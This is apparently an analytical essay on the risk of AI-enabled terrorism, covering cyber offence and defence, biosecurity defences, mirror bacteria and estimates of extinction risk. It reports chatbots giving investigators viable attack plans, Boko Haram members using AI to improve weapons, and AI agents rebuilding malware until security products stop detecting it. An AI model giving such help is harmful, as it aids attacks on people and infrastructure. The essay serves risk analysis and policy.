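In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to work out what caused it. In October 2026 Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues applied the method to terrorism in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They looked for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could lead to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ended with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

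In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers in such an event to use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a closed one with poor safeguards. He considers the risk credible within months or a year or two, if not already, but he is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks. There is less open research on biological and chemical attacks, and no major incident has happened yet.

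The prediction about models is hard to test, because if the attackers used a closed model, people could take the attack itself as proof that its safeguards were poor. The prediction could fail only if someone listed the well-protected models in advance. Casper's remark that "something's eventually going to happen" can't be proved wrong, because it has no deadline. His expectation about timing is easier to test, because two years without an incident would count against it.

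The definition's threshold is also low for this subject. An attack that destroyed $1 billion of property and killed nobody would qualify, while it would take 24 million attacks that each killed 50 people to reach Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. The pre-mortem is about the first serious warning, so its predictions could all come true without showing that a small group can threaten civilisation.

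### Why sceptics expect little change

Sceptics doubt that terrorists will want complicated weapons even if AI can explain them. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, and expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles account for more than 80 percent of attacks recorded in the past decade, according to Exame's report on the study, *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Testing a new weapon takes time and money and gives the police more chances to notice. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center argues that terrorists have preferred cheap and reliable technology, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical.

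AI also leaves several older obstacles in place. A chatbot can explain a procedure, but its user still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Beginners in the trial had the first two, and about 19 in 20 still failed. Organisation is another obstacle. Better advice might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, but it would not have made Asahara more willing to hear bad news.

This is a good argument about most terrorists but a weaker one about the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible, because a habit that explains 80 percent of attacks may not apply to the most extreme one. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* accepts that the fears of the years after September 11 were exaggerated, but argues that AI and synthetic biology could make them realistic. It finds the warnings more credible now because they come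 from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. Those leaders know their models well, but they know much less about terrorists, and they benefit when people believe their products are powerful.

The best evidence that AI already helps violent people without specialist training is about ordinary weapons. A researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, for Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The former members described using leading AI models since 2023 to improve their weapons, tactics and security. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." The same article reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots in November 2026.

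The interviews show that the group used AI and found it valuable, but not how much it added, since there was no similar group without AI for comparison. The plans are limited, like other planning exercises, because nobody tried to carry them out. The researcher says none of these uses has yet reached the scale of a catastrophic attack.

Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. That would be reasonable if the aim were to prevent the attacks AI is most likely to assist in the near future. But guns and bombs kill people a few at a time, and making their users more accurate would not let a small group do nearly as much harm as it could with a contagious disease.

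## Whether defence keeps pace with attack

Uplift measures only what AI does for attackers, but defenders can use the same models. If targets prepare quickly enough, attackers can become more capable without doing more harm. EternalBlue, for example, was useless against a computer that already had Microsoft's fix.

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of causing a given harm with the cost of preventing it. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending ones, the ratio is three to one and the defender has the advantage.

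The ratio of attack costs to defence costs doesn't settle whether defence can keep pace with small groups, because they are usually far poorer than the governments and companies they attack. Suppose a group could cause a disaster for $1 million and preventing it would cost $50 million. Any large government could afford that. But if there were a thousand possible disasters of this kind, preventing them all would cost $50 billion, while the group would still need to cause only one. A defence that works against many kinds of attack is therefore worth far more than one that stops a single method.

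Defences can also create new weaknesses. After the September 11 attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Andreas Lubitz used one of these doors to lock out his captain on the Germanwings flight.

### Ten flaws and two teams

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. Some earlier definitions assumed that the ratio needed for a successful attack stays the same, so that if $3 million of attacking forces beats $1 million of defences, $6 million beats $2 million. That assumption is often wrong. An army can go round a wall that covers half a border, so extending the wall along the whole border much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

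Software has gaps of a similar kind. A flaw that attackers know about and the software's developers do not is called a zero-day. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, A the number the attacker's effort would find, and D the number the defender's effort would find. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to hold

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

zero-days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender misses.

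Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally hard for the ten flaws in a program. If each finds one, the defender will probably find a different one, so the attacker expects 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the attacker expects 5 × 5/10 = 2.5, the maximum. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none, because the defender has fixed everything. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

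The attacker can gain in the first phase even when the defender works much harder. Suppose there are ten flaws to find, and the defender puts in five times the attacker's effort, enough to find 0.5 flaws to the attacker's 0.1. The attacker then expects 0.095 zero-days. If AI makes both sides ten times as productive, the defender finds five flaws and the attacker finds one, so the attacker expects 0.5 zero-days, about five times as many as before. If productivity then doubles, the defender finds all ten flaws and the attacker has no zero-days.

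Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern held when they relaxed several of their assumptions. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when they use similar tools, the defender does better. They considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence in the long run, provided defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

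The formula covers only undiscovered flaws, so it leaves out the time between finding a flaw and getting every user to install the fix. The table gives the average number of flaws per computer that would be open to attack if 30 percent of computers never received fixes and attackers could read about every flaw the defender publishes.

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Zero-days | Published flaws left unfixed | Total |
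|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The total still falls eventually, but by much less. Only the 30 percent are still in danger, because they have ten known flaws each while everyone else has none.

### What AI has done for hackers

By 2026 both attackers and defenders of software were using AI. Anthropic reported in September that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals, based on attacks it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An activist using stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy had each kept up campaigns against many victims. The company thought such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

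One criminal, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Another intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

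The spy, whom Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence, used AI to avoid detection. Normally, once security products detect a piece of malware, someone on the attacker's side has to rewrite it. In this operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Anthropic concluded that this had moved the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory".

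In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned over a year, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised AI tools to work together, and no longer for their technical skill.

These cases are good evidence that individuals can now run operations that used to need a team. They are weaker evidence of how much AI added, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and had no similar attackers without AI for comparison. The harm was theft, spying and extortion. A lone criminal with hundreds of corporate victims has a lot of leverage for a criminal, but nobody in these cases came close to causing mass casualties.

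### More than 100,000 flaws

By mid-November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of the flaws, a share that has stayed steady.

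Because the number of flaws doubled, a steady 1.4 percent share means that the number exploited doubled too. Google's researchers use a stricter count, in which attackers had exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that this count still rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate increased by about two-thirds. Neither count measures damage, and a single flaw can do more damage than a thousand others, as NotPetya showed.

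Most of the growth came from flaws that developers had already published, which is the problem the basic formula leaves out. Attackers may be using AI to work out what each fix repairs and then attack whoever has not installed it. The number of exploited zero-days rose less, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although it reached 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Google has also reported the first zero-day attack tool that it believes an attacker built with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

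Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. AI-found flaws do not seem to be more attractive targets in general. VulnCheck (2026) counted 1,061 of them in the first half of the year, and attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent), about the same share as for all flaws. But some are very attractive. After an AI agent found a serious flaw in a remote-access product, one group was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more within a week.

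The number of new flaws is growing too. Google counted more than 1,500 in AI-related software in 2026. If companies add software faster than anyone can check it, defenders may never reach the bottom row of the table.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each project, many of them volunteers. Anthropic (2026) published these figures for 2 November:

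| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

(More than half of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.)

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixed flaws and calls the result a "staggering failure". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 with 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported. On these figures, about 4 percent were fixed, compared with 12 percent on Anthropic's count.

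According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the counts differ because VulnCheck included only entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have closed. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its tone but does not make its numbers wrong.

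Both percentages understate what maintainers will eventually fix. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November, so about 63 percent of the entries were less than two months old. But only 15 more entries were marked as fixed in that time. Maintainers have good reasons to be slow, since they have to read each report to find out whether it describes a real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones.

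Anthropic is also limited by human labour, and has not yet reported some of the flaws it has confirmed because it lacks the people to do so. AI has made it very easy to find possible flaws, but people still do much of the checking, repairing and testing.

Anthropic marked about 1,650 entries in the ledger as duplicates, more than a fifth of the total. VulnCheck treats this as a sign of failure, since somebody else had found the flaws first. But it is also mildly encouraging, because it suggests that different searchers now find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to do better when that happens. The benefit depends on how quickly fixes arrive, since an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it until then.

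Large companies have been much quicker than volunteers. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for its Chrome browser between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025, and that Oracle released 3,561, up from 1,379. These fixes protect only users who receive and install them. In India, Windows 10 accounted for about 41 percent of web traffic from Windows desktops in September, and Microsoft now sends security fixes for it only to people who sign up for an extended service. About one in five Android phones there runs a version that no longer receives Google's critical system fixes.

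Businesses also have reason to delay patching, because a fix can break something else. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the "unintended consequences of patching" were partly behind several recent outages.

Some equipment will never get a fix. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for sabotaging the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets, and French investigators found refrigeration controllers from one manufacturer among the compromised equipment. In March, the manufacturer stopped issuing fixes for a current model in that range. Within two hours of VulnCheck publishing 14 flaws in that model, attackers unconnected with the sabotage were trying to use one. The shoppers whose food spoiled had no say in what equipment the supermarkets installed.

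### Why biology is harder to patch

In software, a defender who finds the same flaw as the attacker can fix it. Defenders in biology often can't do the equivalent, because discovering that a virus could cause a pandemic does not give them a vaccine. Garfinkel and Dafoe list pathogens as a case for future work. Their first condition for defence to win eventually is that a defender who fully covers a point of attack can hold it, which is much harder to achieve when defenders must deal with one virus at a time.

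Vaccines, the medical equivalent of a patch, are also slow to arrive. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorised a COVID-19 vaccine until that December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Governments and companies have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

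Even 100 days may be too long. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infected people and the number doubles every three days. There would be about 100,000 cases after 30 days and 3.3 million after 45. Real outbreaks slow down as people take precautions and become immune, but the disease could still reach most of the world before anyone received a dose. Omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus that scientists reported in November 2021, dominated infections worldwide within about ten weeks.

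Other defences work even when the pathogen is unknown. Good respirators and school air filters remove airborne particles whatever they carry. In terms of the wall example, a vaccine against one virus guards a single post on an almost endless border, while cleaning the air protects a long stretch of it.

### Delay, Detect, Defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, built a programme around this idea in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic on their own. He gave little weight to hands-on skill, and most beginners in the laboratory trial of AI help still failed for lack of it. But his proposals make sense even if the number is much smaller.

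**Delay** means keeping the most dangerous knowledge and materials from spreading. Esvelt wants a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test bans, against experiments that would identify which viruses could cause a pandemic. He also wants companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA. Virus researchers reply that they need to know which viruses are dangerous in order to prepare. Esvelt thinks the benefit is small, because nobody can prove that a vaccine protects people until the disease is spreading among them. The US aid agency closed a $125 million virus-hunting programme in 2023 after officials and scientists raised safety concerns.

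**Detect** means finding an outbreak early without knowing what to look for. Laboratories would regularly sequence all the genetic material in samples such as sewage and look for any sequence becoming exponentially more common. In the outbreak above, an alarm on day 30 instead of day 45 would mean about 32 times fewer cases when the response began. Early detection matters most for diseases that spread silently, such as HIV, which infected people for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

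**Defend** means preventing infections with equipment prepared in advance. Esvelt wants every essential worker to have protective equipment good enough that they would keep supplying food, water and power in a severe pandemic. He also favours germicidal lamps that could make the air safer in occupied rooms, if research confirms that they are safe and effective enough.

Small differences in adoption can decide whether such measures work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and that respirators block 90 percent of transmission when worn. If people wear them in 70 percent of encounters, each case leads to 3 × (1 − 0.63) = 1.11 new ones, and 1,000 cases become about 2,800 after ten rounds of infection. If people wear them in 80 percent, each case leads to 0.84 new ones, and 1,000 cases shrink to about 175. People who never wear one also benefit, because fewer people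 around them are infectious.

The weakness of Esvelt's plan is that somebody has to pay for it in years without a pandemic. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion respirators the country might need. Poorer countries are even less likely to hold enough, so an outbreak that rich countries contained could still kill enormous numbers of people elsewhere. The plan is probably the best available answer to a fast-spreading disease, but most of it does not yet exist at the scale he describes.

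### Getting the defences first

In 2002 Bostrom named the general principle differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. The principle assumes that people will eventually invent most things that are possible and useful, but that the order can still change. A world that gets cheap ways to clean indoor air before it gets cheap engineered viruses is much safer than one that gets them in the reverse order.

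Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish defensive technologies, such as vaccines, from safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, and from substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. It is hard to tell beforehand which kind a technology will be. Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds software flaws, so a funder cannot speed up only its defensive use by building it. But a company can choose who gets it first, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) forecasts, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe did, that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk".

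Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the principle into a broader programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. He wants people to build technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, from clean air and vaccines to secure software and better ways of checking information. Part of his argument is that people can govern themselves more freely where defence is easy, and he gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

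Buterin's approach can make progress without a treaty because few people object to clean air. Its weakness is that the people who pay for a defence often aren't the ones who benefit. The owner of an office pays for air filters, while much of the benefit goes to the workers' families and to strangers on the train. Open-source maintainers repair software that rich companies use for free. Markets tend to supply too little of such defences, so d/acc needs public money or rules as well as inventors. In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin accepted that defences might not be ready if extremely capable AI arrived within a few years. He discussed making companies or users liable for harm and, as a last resort, a way of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

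Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former board member of OpenAI, assumes that dangerous AI capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the first system with a new capability is expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, and that trying to stop the spread permanently would require very intrusive controls. She proposes preparing for a new capability during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the interval before it becomes widely available.

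In biology, governments would treat a company's announcement that its model could help beginners make a known weapon as the start of a limited period to prepare. They would use that time to screen DNA orders, stock equipment and improve detection.

Toner's proposal is realistic about how quickly AI spreads, and Glasswing is an early test of it. The hackers in Anthropic's September report used weaker Claude models than Glasswing's partners had, so defenders did get a head start. Large companies used it well, volunteers used it much less well, and many users have not installed the resulting fixes. A one-year buffer might be long enough to repair a browser, but it is too short to replace old phones across India or to put air filters in most of the world's schools. Nobody knows in advance how long a buffer will last, and it will end early if somebody steals the model.

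### When there is nothing to install

All these proposals assume that a defence exists or that somebody can find one in time. Nuclear weapons are the standard counterexample. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that missile defence probably gets worse for the defender as both sides build more, because interceptors sometimes miss and cannot form a complete barrier. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works nine times in ten, one missile gets through out of ten, and 100 get through out of 1,000. Even one nuclear warhead getting through is a catastrophe. Governments have relied on deterrence and on control of materials instead, and deterrence would not work on someone who wanted to die.

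Biology may contain similar cases. In December 2024, 38 scientists, Esvelt among them, warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life, and that existing countermeasures might not be enough. Nobody can make such an organism yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Respirators and filters would do little against an organism that could persist in soil and infect crops. Of Esvelt's three measures, that leaves mainly delay, which works only as long as everyone able to build mirror bacteria agrees not to.

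## How far a mass-casualty attack is from an existential catastrophe

Mirror bacteria are an extreme case, because almost any other weapon a small group might use would leave most people alive even if every defence failed. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. To cause one, an attack would have to reach nearly everyone, overcome whatever people did to stop it, and leave the survivors unable to recover.

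Those conditions are hard to meet together. A disease that infected 95 percent of people and killed 98 percent of those infected would kill 93 percent of humanity and leave about 550 million people, roughly the world's population in 1600. A disease that killed 9,999 people in every 10,000 would leave 800,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, adds that people live in a very wide range of environments and can study a threat while it is happening.

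Disease has nearly destroyed whole peoples. The Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost 98 percent of their population after Europeans brought several new diseases, although their descendants still live in Vermont and Quebec. Researchers have confirmed only one extinction from disease among other mammals, that of a rat species on small, remote Christmas Island.

Much less is known about recovery. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and civilisation faltered and then recovered. Modern cities might cope worse than medieval towns because they depend on power grids and food from other continents, but survivors today would also inherit far more knowledge and equipment.

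### Four estimates of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to estimate the chance that biological weapons would wipe out humanity. They had no past case, so they used three methods, one of them twice, and presented the results as first guesses.

| Method | Main assumptions | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Median answer about engineered pandemics at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk | 1 in 50 by 2100 |
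| Risky research | One in 10,000 pandemics caused by such research is an existential catastrophe | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 per century |
| Terrorism curve | One attack a year, with tolls that follow a power law up to 5 billion deaths and beyond | 1 in 7,000 per century |
| War curve | One war every two years, on a similar curve | 1 in 20,000 per century |

The research estimate starts from a report by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally cause a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of a pandemic each year. To estimate the chance of an existential pandemic, they multiplied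 that by one in 10,000, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

The extinction estimates from the two curves also depend on a guess. An attack that killed 5 billion people would leave about 3 billion alive today, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in ten such disasters would lead to extinction as society broke down. The historical data give no reason to choose one in ten over one in two or one in a thousand.

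The highest of these figures is 12,500 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that the true risk could lie orders of magnitude outside the range, partly because methods based on history leave out future technology. They cite Rees as a scholar who puts the risk higher, but they misread his odds for the fate of civilisation as odds of human extinction.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. His figure for engineered pandemics is about 240 times the estimate from the terrorism curve, partly because he includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and counts accidents and state weapons as well as terrorism.

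Whether spending to reduce extinction risk is worthwhile depends partly on how large the risk is. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk by 1 percent of its value. If future generations count fully, this is cheap on all their estimates, at no more than $1,600 per year of life saved. If a government discounts future lives by 5 percent a year, the cost based on the terrorism and war curves is $190,000 to $500,000, well above the $100,000 that rich countries usually consider reasonable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the break-even risk at about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 percent a century. Ord's figure is above that, and their own historical estimates are far below it.

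### Thorstad's objection

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) looked in Ord's chapter for an argument behind the 1 in 30 estimate and did not find one. He accepts most of the facts Ord presents, including that pathogens have escaped from laboratories, that the Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, and that biotechnology is getting cheaper. But scientists who think the existential risk is tiny accept these facts too. Thorstad notes that the thousand-page Gryphon report modelled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk.

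Thorstad also objects to what Ord leaves out. Ord describes the size of the Soviet programme without saying how far it fell short of a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. He suggests that states might build a world-ending pathogen as a deterrent, but does not explain why they would want one instead of nuclear weapons. Ord then asks what will happen when groups like Aum Shinrikyo can cause a pandemic. Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument, and denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity.

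Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100. They argued that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it is now, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about that year. Another commenter answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, but still found Ord's 3 percent ad hoc. One reader also criticised Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical, because the reader could trace it only to two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four.

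Thorstad is right that Ord does not derive the number, and Ord offers his estimates only as the right order of magnitude. But the lack of a justification for 1 in 30 does not justify one in a million. Someone who finds both sides' arguments thin should have a wide range of uncertainty, which is uncomfortable when the decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 1 percent. *Critical review of The Precipice*, another essay on the forum, suggests leaning towards the lower end because people have long predicted the end of the world and their record is poor.

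### From thousands of deaths to billions

Aaron Clauset and his colleagues found that the death tolls of terrorist attacks follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which events far larger than the average are rare but not extremely rare. According to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, if human heights followed a power law with the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

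In a later paper, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Ryan Woodard tested whether the September 11 attacks were an outlier. They removed the attack on New York from the data, fitted curves to the rest, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. A power law gave 30 to 35 percent. Two other heavy-tailed curves, which fit the data about equally well, gave 19 and 11 percent, so an attack that large was unlikely but not an outlier under any of the three.

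They also forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021 if terrorism stayed at its 2007 level. None happened, which was the more likely outcome under their forecast.

This is a sensible use of the method, because it extends the curve only from attacks that killed about 500 people to one that killed 2,749. Reaching 5 billion deaths would mean extending it by a further factor of 1.8 million. The three curves differ by a factor of three at 2,749 deaths. They would differ enormously at 5 billion, because two of them eventually fall faster than any power law, and we cannot tell from the data which curve is right.

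Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism curve is weaker still. Its exponent matches the one that Clauset and his colleagues give for chemical and biological attacks in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, which comes from only 19 events. Millett and Snyder-Beattie read the curve as a count of deaths, but those events are counted in casualties, including the injured. The largest, the Tokyo sarin attack, killed 13 people but is entered as about 5,000 casualties, a figure that Clauset and his colleagues call too high.

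The table shows how much the answer depends on the exponent. The middle rows move it by one standard error in each direction.

| Curve | Yearly chance of an attack that kills over 5 billion |
|---|---|
| 19 chemical and biological attacks, exponent 1.5, one attack a year | 1 in 71,000 |
| The same, exponent 1.3 | 1 in 800 |
| The same, exponent 1.7 | 1 in 6 million |
| All terrorist attacks, deaths only, exponent 2.4, 2,000 deadly attacks a year | about 1 in 10 billion |

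Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumed rate of one attack a year is also too high, because their curve starts at one death and so covers only fatal attacks. Their own source lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. Including only fatal attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold.

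There are deeper reasons not to trust the curve at that distance. Clauset and his colleagues suggest that it arises because long planning makes an attack deadlier but also gives the police more time to stop it. If planning for ten times as many deaths meant that only one plot in 25 survived, the tolls would follow roughly the exponent in the data. In their model the toll grows only up to a limit set by the weapon or the target, so the model does not justify extending the curve past what the weapons can do. Deaths also cannot exceed the world's population, so Taleb and Cirillo, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), treat war deaths as a bounded quantity that looks like a power law only over part of its range.

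The curve could also be wrong in the other direction, because no attack in the data spread from person to person on a large scale. If a small group gained a contagious weapon, the record of past attacks would be a very poor guide to it. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that statisticians who discussed Clauset and Woodard's paper questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. That assumption is hard to defend over a decade, and much harder over a century of new technology.

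### What has happened since the warning about mirror bacteria

In 2024, scientists warned that mirror bacteria might escape immune systems and also resist the organisms that normally eat bacteria, so they could spread through wild ecosystems as well as people and crops. This warning does not depend on extrapolating from a statistical curve. Mirror bacteria come closer than an ordinary pandemic to meeting all the conditions for extinction, because people who survived in remote places could still lose their food supply.

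Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) notes that the technical report behind the warning covered both deliberate and accidental routes to disaster. A small group could not cause such a disaster deliberately until leading laboratories had done most of the science, so restraint by those laboratories would protect against terrorists as well as accidents.

The response has been unusually fast for a technology that does not exist:

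- Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of them used to pursue that goal. A German government advisory committee also examined the 2024 analysis independently.
- Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and later in Manchester. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work.
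- The US National Academies held a workshop on the risks, the benefits and the points at which governments might step in.
- In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, as BBC Science Focus reports.

These are recommendations and funding decisions, not laws. Agreement has come easily partly because mirror bacteria seem to have few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave states a strategic advantage. Deciding what to do about earlier steps toward making them is harder, because individual mirror molecules may make good medicines and researchers want to keep studying them.

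Some scientists think the warning overstates the danger. In AAI (2025), from the American Association of Immunologists, Dr Perrin said the warning needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might work. This is a reasonable doubt about whether the harm would be total, but a weak reason to run the experiment, because nobody could safely release the organism to find out.

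### War, collapse and emergency rule

An attack need not kill billions directly to lead to an existential catastrophe. In June 1914 a handful of young conspirators in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife, setting off a war between the great powers of Europe within six weeks. Historians still argue about how much the assassination caused the war and how much it was an excuse.

Something similar nearly happened between nuclear powers. Five gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001 and killed nine people. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two countries kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers facing each other for most of the following year. A study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that a nuclear war between them could kill over 2 billion people, mostly through famine, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. Either would exceed Bostrom's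 threshold for civilisational devastation. Another team of modellers expects much less soot and a milder effect on the climate, so these totals are disputed.

Having less time to decide would make this route more dangerous. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, thought his brother's government would have chosen a riskier course if it had had only 24 hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the same events ten times faster, so that the crisis lasts 31 hours and leaves only 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. After a biological attack, a government might need weeks to identify the attacker, and a group that wanted a war would have good reason to leave false clues.

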